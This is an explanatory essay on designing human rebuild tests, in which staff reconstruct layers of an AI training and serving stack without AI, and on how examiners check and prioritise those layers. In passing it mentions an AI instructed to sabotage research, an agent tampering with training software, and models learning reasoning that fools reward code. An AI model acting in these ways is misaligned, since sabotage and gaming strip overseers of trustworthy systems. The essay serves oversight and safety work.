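# Choosing which layers of an AI training and serving stack a human rebuild test should cover

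## What is a human rebuild test, and what are the layers of an AI stack?

In a human rebuild test, people reconstruct a working part of an AI stack without help from AI, and an examiner then checks what they built. The stack is everything a company needs to train a language model and run it for users: the programs that gather text, adjust the model and answer requests, and the chips and system software underneath. A layer is a part of the stack with its own job, inputs and outputs. Examples include the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, and the optimizer, which changes the model after each batch of text.

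Rebuilding the whole stack would cost too much, so every test needs a scope, the set of layers that participants must rebuild. Everything else belongs to the trusted base, the hardware and software that participants are given and can rely on. The working assumption is that participants use no AI tools, not even autocompletion in their code editor, and that they receive working hardware, so nobody has to make a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. It is unclear whether participants should be allowed to use internal manuals that a model wrote before the test. The simplest course is probably to allow them and record who used them.

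### Why the question has come up

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation as of mid-August. Agents are AI systems that write and run code on their own. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the humans worked.

The figure comes from adding up the running time of all the agents and dividing by an eight-hour day, which makes 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Many of those hours overlap, and the total should not be read as three days of human research. People also still guide the agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human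 intervention, and that the agents' success varies a great deal with the kind of task.

A smaller detail from OpenAI matters more for a rebuild test. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The people who ran them are presumably getting less practice at diagnosing other people's failures, though this doesn't prove that anyone's skill has declined.

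Human attention seems to be declining elsewhere too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Bodkin and colleagues also counted review comments in public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, comments from human reviewers per thousand lines fell by 64 percent on changes with traceable AI use and by 54 percent on other changes. This evidence is at most suggestive, because fewer comments could mean cleaner code and public projects may not reflect what happens inside a frontier lab.

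In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. "Oversight capacity" is the ability to do this, which requires expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The "oversight gap" is the oversight the process needs minus the oversight it gets. They warn that automation could widen this gap if researchers do less hands-on work and lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code they need to spot errors.

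To track all this, they propose fourteen metrics, three of which bear on oversight capacity: experiments on whether a company's oversight systems catch an AI instructed to sabotage research, surveys of how helpful staff find AI for oversight, and the headcount and performance of researchers, which a company might estimate from salaries or code commits. One metric compares human-only teams with AI-only and mixed teams, and another includes human baselines where they exist, but both use the performance of people working without AI as a reference for judging the AI. None of the fourteen has people rebuild a system unaided, so a company could report all of them without learning whether its staff can still write a working optimizer.

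The nearest published proposal is the comprehension audit of Bodkin and colleagues. Auditors pick a piece of research, and the people responsible for it explain it in a meeting of about ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. If they fail, releases that depend on the work stop until they have closed the gap in their understanding. Auditing only 17 contributions at random gives a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure if a quarter of the lab's contributions would fail. An audit covers far more work per hour than a rebuild could, but a person may explain a design well and still be unable to get it running. A rebuild doesn't show whether someone understands the company's own system, since they may write a good tokenizer from first principles without knowing about the odd decisions in the company's.

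*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends rotations in which defence and aerospace operators work without algorithmic support, and *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests temporarily removing the AI tool to see whether work continues safely. PostTrainBench, which Clark (2026) describes in *ImportAI 449*, looks most like a rebuild test in form, but its participants are AI agents. Each gets ten hours on a single GPU to build a whole pipeline for the later stages of training from scratch. No one appears to have published a human version. The rebuild test is therefore a proposal, and the evidence on how to design one comes from related work: reported failures, studies of bugs, AI-written systems, teaching courses and safety engineering practice.

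### What a test could be for

One purpose is restoring service after a failure. If the software that runs a company's models breaks down, and the agents that would normally repair it run on that same software, people would have to repair it. Some faults need people even when the agents are available. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

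*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) examines whether people would be ready to work without automation. It models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In the simulation, a better checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works, but it also makes practice seem less worthwhile, so the organisation stops practising. When the checker fails, its staff find only 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent in an organisation with the worse checker. The closest real evidence the paper cites is an observational study of colonoscopies. After doctors began using AI-assisted detection, their detection of precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, though the study cannot isolate loss of skill as the cause.

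Their arithmetic on retraining applies to any plan to relearn a layer after it breaks. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training takes effect. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To stay at or above 1 for the present decision and the next three, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Training people after the failure therefore does not help with decisions made before the training takes effect. Nuclear plant regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active.

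Another purpose of a rebuild test is to help check safety claims about a model. A developer might claim that it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, or that a test score shows the model can't do some dangerous task. Both claims depend on code, so someone has to be able to read that code and understand what it does. A rebuild shows whether the staff understand the layer well enough to reproduce it, and gives them a second, independent version whose results they can compare with the original's.

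A fair objection to rebuilding for this purpose is that checking and making are different skills. Gan and Gan point out that people can keep the ability to check without keeping every task through which they learned it. An examiner could instead plant known faults in existing code and count how many the staff find, along with any false alarms. This would take less work than a rebuild and be closer to a reviewer's job, but it would only measure how well staff detect the kinds of fault the examiner thought of. A rebuild therefore needs more justification here than it does for restoring service, where the ability to build is plainly part of what the company needs.

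The most demanding purpose is to be able to train a model again from scratch. A company might want this if it could no longer trust its existing model or the code that produced it, for instance after discovering that an agent had tampered with the training software. People can train a model from scratch at small scale. In Stanford's course CS336, which ran from the end of March to early June in 2026, students write a tokenizer, a model and an optimizer, spread training over several GPUs, clean raw web pages into training data, and apply reinforcement learning to mathematics problems. Their models are tiny compared with commercial ones. The work is also not quite unaided, because students may ask a chatbot about low-level programming or general concepts, though they may not use it to solve an assignment.

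### One sentence on its way through the stack

Suppose that someone writes on a bicycle forum: "Tighten the left pedal anticlockwise." The sentence can serve to show what each layer does.

During collection, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves what it finds) downloads the forum page together with its menus and adverts. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages.

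Filtering software then extracts the readable text and discards pages that look like spam or that the developer does not want. Deduplication removes copies, so if three other sites reposted the pedal advice, the model will normally train on it only once. A mistake at this stage is hard to see later because the model never learns from whatever the filters removed.

The tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. "Anticlockwise" might become three tokens. The tokenizer has to use the same list during and after training, because a different list would turn the same sentence into different numbers.

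Now the model itself comes in. It consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and of rules for combining them with the input. In the forward pass the program feeds in the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. For one token it is

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave "anti" a probability of 0.02 after "Tighten the left pedal", the loss is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7.

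The backward pass calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight.

The optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g is the weight's gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. Most optimizers for language models also keep running averages of past gradients from step to step. After one step, the pedal sentence is very slightly more probable.

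A large model does not fit on one GPU, and training it on one would take far too long even if it did. Engineers therefore split the text, the model, or both across many GPUs. The GPUs stay synchronized through collective communication, which consists of operations that combine or share data among many processors, such as summing the gradients that each has computed from its own text.

Long runs break down, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which the run can resume. The training state includes the optimizer's averages and the current position in the data. Without that position, a restarted run might read the pedal sentence twice or skip it.

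The model can now continue a text, but it is not yet good at answering questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software called reward code scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For example, when asked which way to tighten a bicycle's left pedal, the model may first write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. The reward code then scores the answer. If the code only searches for the word "anticlockwise", it gives full marks to the wrong answer "clockwise, not anticlockwise", and training makes that answer more likely.

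An evaluation harness is the software that gives test questions to the finished model, extracts its answers and scores them. It works much like reward code, but its scores affect people's opinion of the model and don't change the weights. For example, if a harness doesn't recognise "counter-clockwise" as a correct answer, the model's score will be too low.

The inference engine is the software that runs a trained model to answer requests. It loads the weights, groups requests from many users, and produces each reply one token at a time. It keeps earlier results in memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token.

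Monitoring software tracks what the model does in use and alerts people, or blocks an action, when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Research* index describes the company's system as layered and meant to let responders step in before an incident grows. Monitoring has nothing to do when the model answers a question about pedals, but when an agent has access to a company's servers, it may be the only thing that can stop a bad action from taking effect.

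Stanford's five assignments follow this route from cleaning web pages to reinforcement learning, and the course has lectures on evaluation and inference. Its syllabus does not mention checkpoints or monitoring, so students could finish every assignment without showing that they can build either.

### Under the model code

Everything described so far depends on software that most users of a model never hear of. For example, the forward pass repeatedly multiplies two tables of numbers, and it relies on this software to do so.

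An engineer writes the multiplication as one line in a framework such as PyTorch, a library of ready-made operations for building and training models. The framework derives the backward pass from the forward pass, so if a test leaves the framework in the trusted base, participants may never have to write a backward pass.

The framework passes the multiplication to a GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. Many kernels come in vendor libraries, which the chip maker supplies and the rest of the stack depends on. For Nvidia's chips, cuBLAS does matrix multiplication and NCCL does collective communication. Nvidia publishes the source code of some of its libraries but not others.

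A compiler translates a kernel's source code into the instructions that the chip executes, and it may rearrange the arithmetic to make it faster. Computers round almost every result, so a different order of operations can change the last digits, and two correct versions of a layer can disagree slightly. An examiner who compares a rebuilt layer with a reference implementation (an existing version of the same layer) therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest numerical difference that still counts as a pass.

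The driver is the part of the system software that lets ordinary programs use the GPU. It reserves memory on the chip, sends kernels to it and reports errors back.

Firmware is software on the device itself. It starts the chip, controls its power and clock speed, and handles some hardware faults before they reach the driver. The only layer below it is the chip, which participants receive with the rest of the hardware.

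## How can the stack be cut into parts that people can rebuild and examiners can check?

Participants and examiners need to know much more about a layer than what it does. For example, two people can each write a working tokenizer and still get different token IDs for the same sentence. Before the test, the examiner therefore has to settle an interface, a written specification, a reference implementation, a tolerance, and a list of what participants receive.

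### What a testable part needs

A layer's interface is the exact form of its inputs and outputs. A tokenizer, for example, takes text and returns a list of whole numbers. Participants can build everything in between however they like. *CS336 Assignment 1 (basics)* (2026), the first assignment handout in Stanford's course on building language models, uses this arrangement. Students start with an empty folder and organise their code as they like. They connect it to the staff's tests through short functions that contain no logic of their own, and they may not edit the tests. Staff can therefore mark very different programs with the same tests.

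The specification fixes the choices that everyone has to make in the same way. The course's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (an English letter takes one byte) and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. In the handout's example text, "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "widest" three times and "newest" six times, so the pairs "es" and "st" both occur nine times. The handout breaks ties by taking the pair that comes later in alphabetical order, which is "st". Someone who took "es" instead would also have a working tokenizer, but it would split some words differently. After six rounds of joining, "lost" would be l-o-st under the handout's rule and l-o-s-t if "es" had been joined first. Without the rule, an examiner who compared token numbers would fail a participant for a difference that does no harm.

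Numerical layers need just as much detail. Unsloth, which makes software for adapting language models, compared several implementations of Google's Gemma model in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024). Some used 16-bit arithmetic for token positions, which need 32-bit, and some used a different variant of one of the model's functions. One constant in the model, the square root of 3072, is 55.4256 but becomes 55.5 in the 16-bit format. A specification that gives only the formulas would not settle these details. Unsloth also suspected a misprint in Google's paper. Either the specification or the reference implementation can be wrong, so an examiner should check them against each other before anyone sits the test.

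Participants shouldn't be able to read the reference implementation, because they might copy it. Stanford tells its students not to look at existing code and writes self-contained handouts so that they don't need to. A company's examiner could give participants stored inputs and outputs but withhold the source code. Staff who remember the company's version will have an advantage, but their memory of it is arguably part of what the test should measure.

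How hard the task is depends on which software is supplied. With PyTorch's ready-made parts, a participant can assemble a language model in a few dozen lines. The supplied software can also have faults. Stanford CS336 found that one lower-precision setting in PyTorch sometimes ran broken kernels on Apple's chips without warning and made training unstable. It would be unfair to blame a participant for such a fault, so the examiner should first run the reference implementation on the machines that participants will use.

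### How Stanford divides the stack

Stanford's course CS336 is the most complete existing division of the stack into parts that people build by hand. The blogger galtay (2025), in *[course] stanford cs336 spring 2025* quotes Percy Liang, one of its teachers, as saying that researchers are losing touch with the technical details of language models and that building everything is meant to correct this. The Stanford CS336 (2025) page lists the same five assignments as the 2026 edition. In 2026, students had about two weeks for each assignment except the third, for which they had one.

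In Assignment 1 of Stanford CS336, students write the tokenizer, the loss, the optimizer, the training loop and a Transformer, the standard design for a language model. They may use almost nothing from torch.nn, torch.nn.functional and torch.optim, three PyTorch collections that hold ready-made layers, the functions behind them and optimizers. The exceptions are the class that marks numbers as trainable weights, containers for grouping layers, and an empty template for optimizers. Students can't even use PyTorch's linear layer, which is little more than one matrix multiplication. They may use the rest of PyTorch, including matrix multiplication and the automatic calculation of gradients.

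The course also covers checkpoints, although they aren't on its public syllabus. Students write one function that saves the weights, the optimizer's state and the step number, and another that restores them.

Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 2 (systems)* (2025) covers speed and multiple GPUs, and the 2026 syllabus describes the same work. Students rebuild attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens before it predicts the next one. The simple method stores a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs a table four times as large. FlashAttention-2 works through the table in small tiles and never stores all of it. Students first write the tiled method in ordinary PyTorch, which is slow but easy to check, and then as a GPU kernel in Triton, a programming language for kernels. They can compare the two versions operation by operation. PyTorch can't work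 out the gradients of a custom kernel, so here students do have to write a backward pass.

Students then spread training over several processes and divide the optimizer's state among them. The staff supply Triton, the communication libraries (NCCL for GPUs and Gloo for CPUs) and a complete solution to Assignment 1. A student whose model is faulty can continue with the staff's version.

Assignment 3 gives students little to rebuild. They send requests to a training service that the staff run, and fit a formula that predicts how well larger models will do. In Assignment 4 they turn pages from Common Crawl into training text, and don't have to write a crawler. According to galtay, this work includes filters for low quality, harmful content and personal information.

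In Stanford CS336's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025), students improve an existing model's mathematics. They train it on worked solutions from a stronger model, then on its own correct solutions, and finally with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. The list of things to implement doesn't include reward code. A supplement to the assignment lets students generate text with vLLM, a widely used inference engine, so the course supplies that layer too. Students do write a basic text generator in Assignment 1, but it serves one request at a time and recomputes everything for each new token.

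The course therefore leaves out reward code, monitoring, a realistic inference engine, the communication library and nearly everything below that library. It also has no separate assignment on the evaluation harness. These omissions are sensible for a ten-week course, but a company that used CS336 unchanged would learn very little about whether its staff can rebuild the software that scores and monitors its models.

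Teachers at NYU have already changed which parts of the stack Stanford's assignments cover. In *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 2* (2026), an adaptation of Stanford's second assignment, students write the attention kernel but don't do distributed training. *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) keeps GRPO but drops the stage in which the model trains on its own correct solutions. These parts were easy to remove, which suggests that Stanford divided the stack in reasonable places.

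### A pass criterion for each layer

The criteria below for the tokenizer, model code, optimizer, kernels and parallel training are close to the checks in CS336. The others are proposals. None of the criteria covers speed, which matters mainly for kernels and inference engines.

| Layer | What the examiner supplies | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and deduplication | Raw web pages | Same decision to keep or discard as the reference on an agreed share of pages; a person reviews the rest |
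| Tokenizer | Training text, test strings, rule for ties | Identical token IDs, and decoding gives back the original text |
| Model code | Fixed weights and token IDs | Outputs match within tolerance |
| Backward pass | Fixed weights, token IDs and loss | Gradients match within tolerance |
| Optimizer | Starting weights and a series of gradients | Weights match within tolerance after several steps |
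| GPU kernel | Inputs of many sizes | Outputs match a plain framework version within tolerance |
| Parallel training | A small model and fixed data | Weights match a single-device run within tolerance; all devices hold identical copies |
| Checkpoints | A training run to interrupt | The resumed run ends with exactly the same weights as an uninterrupted one |
| Reward code | Stored attempts, some of them written to fool it | Same score on every attempt |
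| Evaluation harness | Stored answers from a model | Same extracted answer and same score on every item |
| Inference engine | Fixed weights and fixed texts | Token probabilities match within tolerance, for one request and for many at once |
| Monitoring | Activity logs with planted bad actions | An alert for every planted action, and false alarms below a set limit |

Some of these criteria may seem stricter than necessary, but judging a harness by its total score alone can hide many disagreements about individual answers. Two harnesses can each mark 70 out of 100 answers as correct and still disagree about 60 of them, if each accepts all 30 that the other rejects.

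The optimizer needs several steps because the first step reveals so little. AdamW, the optimizer in Assignment 1, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g and another, v, of its square. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how quickly the averages change. Leaving aside a separate term that shrinks the weights, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the first update has the size

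α × [√(1 − β₂) / (1 − β₁)] × [(1 − β₁)g / (√(1 − β₂) |g|)] = α × g/|g|,

where α is the learning rate. Both settings cancel out. A participant could have the wrong value for either and pass a one-step test perfectly.

CS336 does not require exact resumption. The course's checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer's state and the step number, but not the state of the random number generator that the training program uses to pick its text. Unless the program derives its random choices from the step number, a resumed run will train on different text from an uninterrupted one. The loss would still look healthy, and this is fine for teaching. In a company, staff would find it harder to repeat part of a run and find out what went wrong.

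### Why correct versions disagree

Half of the criteria allow a tolerance because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for careful work in machine learning, holds about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. The computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. The order of the operations then changes the answer:

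(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Both results are correct 32-bit arithmetic. Layers of a language model add up thousands of numbers at a time, and a kernel that works in tiles adds them in a different order from one that adds them in sequence. The results usually differ by far less than in this example, but they rarely match exactly.

Lower precision makes rounding errors larger. One exercise in Stanford CS336 has students add 0.01 to a running total a thousand times. The result is about 10.0001 with a 32-bit total and about 9.95 with a 16-bit total, so a tolerance that suits one format would not work for the other.

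Inference engines add a further complication because they process requests from many users in batches. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines, who trace most of the variation in models' answers to batch sizes that change with server load. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary of that work by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs. With kernels that do the arithmetic the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched, though full consistency added about 34 percent overhead.

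This is why the table compares token probabilities rather than finished replies. When the model gives two possible next words almost the same probability, a difference in the seventh digit can decide which one the engine picks, and everything after that word may be different. If the examiner instead feeds both engines the same fixed text and compares their probabilities at each position, the differences remain small.

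Some layers can still match exactly, such as a tokenizer or a harness that marks answers right or wrong, because neither rounds anything. Copies of a model on different devices should also be identical to one another, even if they differ slightly from a single-device run, because each device applies the same update from the same combined gradient. An examiner who allowed a tolerance between copies could miss when they begin to drift apart.

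Where a tolerance is necessary, the examiner can measure it by running the reference implementation several times with different batch sizes and orders of addition, and once in 64-bit arithmetic for comparison. The largest difference among these runs shows how far two correct versions may disagree. The examiner should set the tolerance slightly above that difference, then add known bugs to the reference and confirm that the buggy versions' outputs fall outside the tolerance.

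### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Passing every test in the table would not show that the layers work together. A bug that became widely known in October 2024 is a clear example. It affected gradient accumulation, a common way of training with batches that don't fit in a GPU's memory. The program splits the batch into smaller pieces, calculates the gradient for each, and adds the gradients up before the optimizer changes the weights. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four pieces of 8 texts each replace a batch of 32. The result should match the whole batch's, apart from rounding.

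The trouble came from the way the programs took averages. Suppose that one piece has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. Across all 100 tokens the mean loss is

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1.

The faulty programs took the mean of each piece and then averaged the two means:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5.

A token in the short piece therefore counted nine times as much as a token in the long one. Each layer worked correctly by itself. The loss function returned the mean for the tokens it received, and the accumulation code averaged the numbers it received. This was a silent failure, meaning that training continued without an error message while its results were wrong.

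Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes how its developers tracked the problem down. They kept the total batch at 16 texts, split it in five different ways, and found that more pieces gave a higher training loss. Many people had blamed rounding, but doing the additions in 32-bit precision had not helped. When the developers removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was the cause. Someone had already noticed the discrepancy in 2021, but the main training libraries began to fix it only three years later, after a second discovery.

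The same experiments show how easily a loose tolerance could have hidden the bug. Unsloth trained a small set of additional weights with and without accumulation and measured the distance between the results (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). Rounding alone produced a distance of 0.0068. With the bug, the distance was between 0.0196 and 0.0286, only about three to four times as much, so an examiner who set the tolerance at 0.03 would have passed every faulty version.

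A boundary test checks two or more layers working together for errors that no layer shows alone. For this bug, the examiner could run the same 100 tokens once as a whole and once in two pieces, and compare the gradients. The pieces must differ in length, because with 50 tokens in each, the two ways of averaging give the same answer and the test misses the bug. The examiner also shouldn't rely on the loss being too high. Unsloth's proof that the faulty version always gives a higher loss assumes that every text has the same total loss, so that short texts have higher means. If the 10 tokens had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 had 2.0, the correct figure would be 1.9 and the faulty one would still be 1.5.

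Comparing gradients works better here than comparing the weights after an optimizer step. AdamW divides the average gradient by its typical size, so an error that doubles or halves every gradient mostly cancels out. Such an error turned up later, when mmathew23, a contributor to Unsloth's code, found that for some models both Unsloth and Hugging Face's Transformers library were scaling the loss down for gradient accumulation. The loss came out too small because the scaling was needed only once.

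A clearer interface would make such mistakes less likely. In Fireworks AI's training service, the caller states whether to divide the accumulated gradients by the number of tokens or by the number of texts, and the division happens once, just before the optimizer step. The specification for a rebuild test should also state which layer does the division and what it divides by.

Similar gaps exist elsewhere in the stack. Models such as Llama 3 use a special marker at the start of each text. Both the conversation template and the tokenizer can add it. AI Engineer's notes on a 2024 conference talk by Unsloth's Han describe cases in which both did, so the model was trained on texts with two markers but received only one in use. Han reported that its accuracy suffered. The template and the tokenizer would both have passed if tested separately. A boundary test would run the same conversation through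 the training code and the inference engine and check that the token IDs are identical.

A checkpoint can also fail to load when the parallel training setup changes. In the training software Forgather, each process can save its own share of the model, but the run can then resume only on the same number of processes. This is a documented limit. A team that lost two of its eight GPUs would be unable to use such a checkpoint, even if it had passed its test. If the company needs to recover from that kind of loss, the examiner should save on eight GPUs and resume on six.

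### One layer or a thin version of the whole stack

An examiner can turn these parts into a test in two main ways. Participants can replace one layer of a working stack, or they can build the whole stack with every layer in its simplest form and a very small model.

Replacing one layer takes fewer resources, and when something fails it is fairly clear where to look. Participants can also work at the company's real scale, with its real data formats. The task resembles restoring service after a single component breaks. But the people who built the surrounding code have already made many of the difficult decisions. Participants implement a given interface, so they never have to work out where one layer should end and the next begin.

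The working stack may also be wrong. In 2023, a correct rebuild of gradient accumulation would have produced different results from the most popular training libraries, and an examiner who trusted those libraries would have marked it as a failure. When a rebuilt layer doesn't match, someone should find out why before recording a result. The mismatch may occasionally be the test's most useful finding.

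A thin version of the whole stack tests the connections between layers, because participants have to make every connection themselves. Assignment 1 of Stanford CS336 comes close to this for the basic layers. Its standard model has about 17 million weights, not counting the table that represents the tokens, and trains on roughly 328 million tokens of simple children's stories. According to the course, a correct and efficient version should take 20 to 30 minutes on one B200, a recent Nvidia GPU, and reach a loss of 1.45 or less on stories it has not seen. Course staff also ran a shorter version on a laptop, which took 36 minutes and reached a loss of 1.80. Computing is therefore a minor expense, and most of the cost is participants' time.

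A loss target is a weak check by itself, though. During training, the model code has to hide later tokens, since otherwise the model can copy the token it is supposed to predict. A participant who forgot this step would get an excellent loss and pass. The mistake would show only when the model generated text, because there would be no later tokens to copy. CS336 also asks for a sample of generated text, and a rebuild test should do the same.

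The thin version also misses problems that appear only at scale. A model of 17 million weights fits on one GPU, so nobody needs to split it up, and a half-hour run will probably finish before any hardware fails. Getting stuck on one part can also keep a participant from attempting the rest. In a University of Washington course on machine learning systems, students build a training loop, spread it over several GPUs and then add reinforcement learning, and each assignment depends on the one before. If a rebuild test had that structure, the examiner would learn nothing about whether a participant who got stuck on the training loop could rebuild the later layers.

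To avoid this, the examiner could hand out a working reference version of each layer at fixed times, as Stanford CS336 does with its solution to Assignment 1, and record which ones the participant had to accept. If the finished stack misses its target, the examiner can swap in the reference versions one at a time until the problem goes away. If replacing only one particular layer fixes it, the fault is probably in that layer. If replacing either of two neighbouring layers fixes it, and both had passed their own tests, the two were probably built on different assumptions.

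## What should decide whether a layer is tested?

Five criteria can guide the choice of which layers are worth participants' time: how bad a failure would be, whether anyone would notice it, how many other layers depend on the layer, how fast the layer changes, and whether people still work on it by hand. Safety engineers have long used the first two, but no published standard appears to apply all five to an AI stack. The last two matter here because a rebuild test checks people's skill as well as the software.

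### The five criteria

A layer counts as safety-critical if its failure could mislead people about what a model was trained to do or is doing, or could disable a safeguard. Suppose an evaluation harness fails to recognise many correct answers in a test of hacking skill. The model scores 20 percent when it should score 70, and the company releases it with weaker safeguards than it needs. This failure stops nothing from running and may take a single line of code to fix, but it is much worse than a training run that crashes and leaves an unreadable checkpoint. In the crash, the company loses all the work since the last good copy, perhaps days of expensive computing, but everyone involved knows what happened.

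Severity also depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know whether its staff could restore service after an outage should worry more about the checkpoint than the harness, because the service can answer users' requests without a harness.

Many layers can fail both in ways that stop the run and in ways that let it continue. If reward code crashes on a badly formatted answer, the run stops within minutes. If the code accidentally grades the chain of thought along with the answer, the run continues and the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well with the grader. The examiner should therefore list the ways a layer can fail and rate each separately.

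Whether anyone would notice a failure is separate from how bad it is. The gradient accumulation bug lasted for three years, but it only made models somewhat worse and hid nothing about their training. Detection time matters because damage builds up. A fault that wastes 20 hours of work a day but is found after one day does less damage than one that wastes one hour a day for 200 days. To rate how noticeable a fault is, an examiner can plant it in a copy of the system and see whether any existing check detects it, and how soon.

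To count a layer's dependents, the examiner follows its output through the stack. Every layer that trains, runs or scores the model needs token IDs, so they all depend on the tokenizer. The inference engine has more dependents than its place near the end of the stack suggests, because in reinforcement learning it usually generates the attempts that the reward code scores. A failure in a layer with many dependents can do more damage, but it can also show up in more places. If the tokenizer assigned different IDs in training and in serving, every reply would be nonsense and someone would notice the same day. The examiner should also count the decisions people make using a layer's output. For example, managers use the evaluation harness's scores to decide whether to release a model, even though there may be no other software that depends on it.

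The rate of change matters because a pass is evidence about the layer as it was on the day of the test. If engineers replace 3 percent of its lines each month, regardless of age, about 69 percent of the original lines (0.97¹²) remain after a year. Line counts are easy to get but crude, since one changed constant can do more harm than a thousand new lines.

A rebuild test is most useful for layers that people used to write by hand and now mostly leave to AI, because the result is uncertain. If three engineers wrote a tokenizer by hand last month, asking them to write another will reveal very little. Testing staff who have never written a GPU kernel also reveals little, because they will almost certainly fail to write a fast one. A company that needs that skill should start with training.

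These criteria overlap. Engineers who work on a layer every day are more likely to notice when it misbehaves, so a lack of practice also makes failures harder to notice. Simply adding up the ratings will therefore count some weaknesses twice.

### How safety engineers rank parts

Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, is a common way of ranking the parts of a system. A team goes through the parts one at a time. For each part it writes down the ways in which the part could fail (its failure modes), the effect of each failure, the likely causes, and the existing checks that might catch it. In the classic version, the team then gives every failure mode three ranks from 1 to 10. Severity, S, is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence, O, is how likely the failure is. Detection, D, runs in the direction that a newcomer might not expect, because 10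 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the ranks to get a risk priority number,

RPN = S × O × D,

and deals with the highest numbers first. For the faulty harness, a team might choose 9 × 4 × 8 = 288, and for the unreadable checkpoint 5 × 4 × 2 = 40.

Critics object to multiplying the ranks because ranks only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, if two failures are equally likely, only severity and detection affect their priority. If the first has ranks of 2 and 6 and the second has ranks of 4 and 4, their products are 12 and 16, so the second comes first. If the team then relabels every 4 as a 3 on both scales and leaves 2 and 6 unchanged, the failures and the order of the ranks stay the same, but the products become 12 and 9, so the first failure now comes first.

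The product can also put a very severe failure below a fairly minor one. Ranks of 10, 2 and 3 give 60, while ranks of 3, 5 and 5 give 75. Quite different failures often tie, because the thousand possible combinations of ranks yield only 120 different products. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies issued a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table of priorities in which severity counts most.

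The five criteria for a rebuild test leave out occurrence, meaning how often each layer fails, because companies rarely publish that figure. The rate of change is a partial substitute, since every change can introduce a fault.

Aviation has a method that avoids the multiplication. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011 as guidance for aircraft software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts it as one way to comply with its rules, though not the only one (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). A safety assessment first establishes what would happen if an aircraft function failed. The severity of that outcome sets the level of the software behind the function, and the developer should then meet every objective for that level. An objective is a result the developer has to demonstrate,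 such as tests that cover all the requirements. The table combines the counts in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* with the consequences in Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?*; both companies sell products for this kind of work.

| Level | Failure condition | What a failure could do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Cause deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Badly reduce safety or the crew's ability to operate the aircraft; cause serious or fatal injuries | 69 |
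| C | Major | Significantly reduce the safety margin or add to the crew's work; cause minor injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slightly reduce the safety margin | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing that affects safety | 0 |

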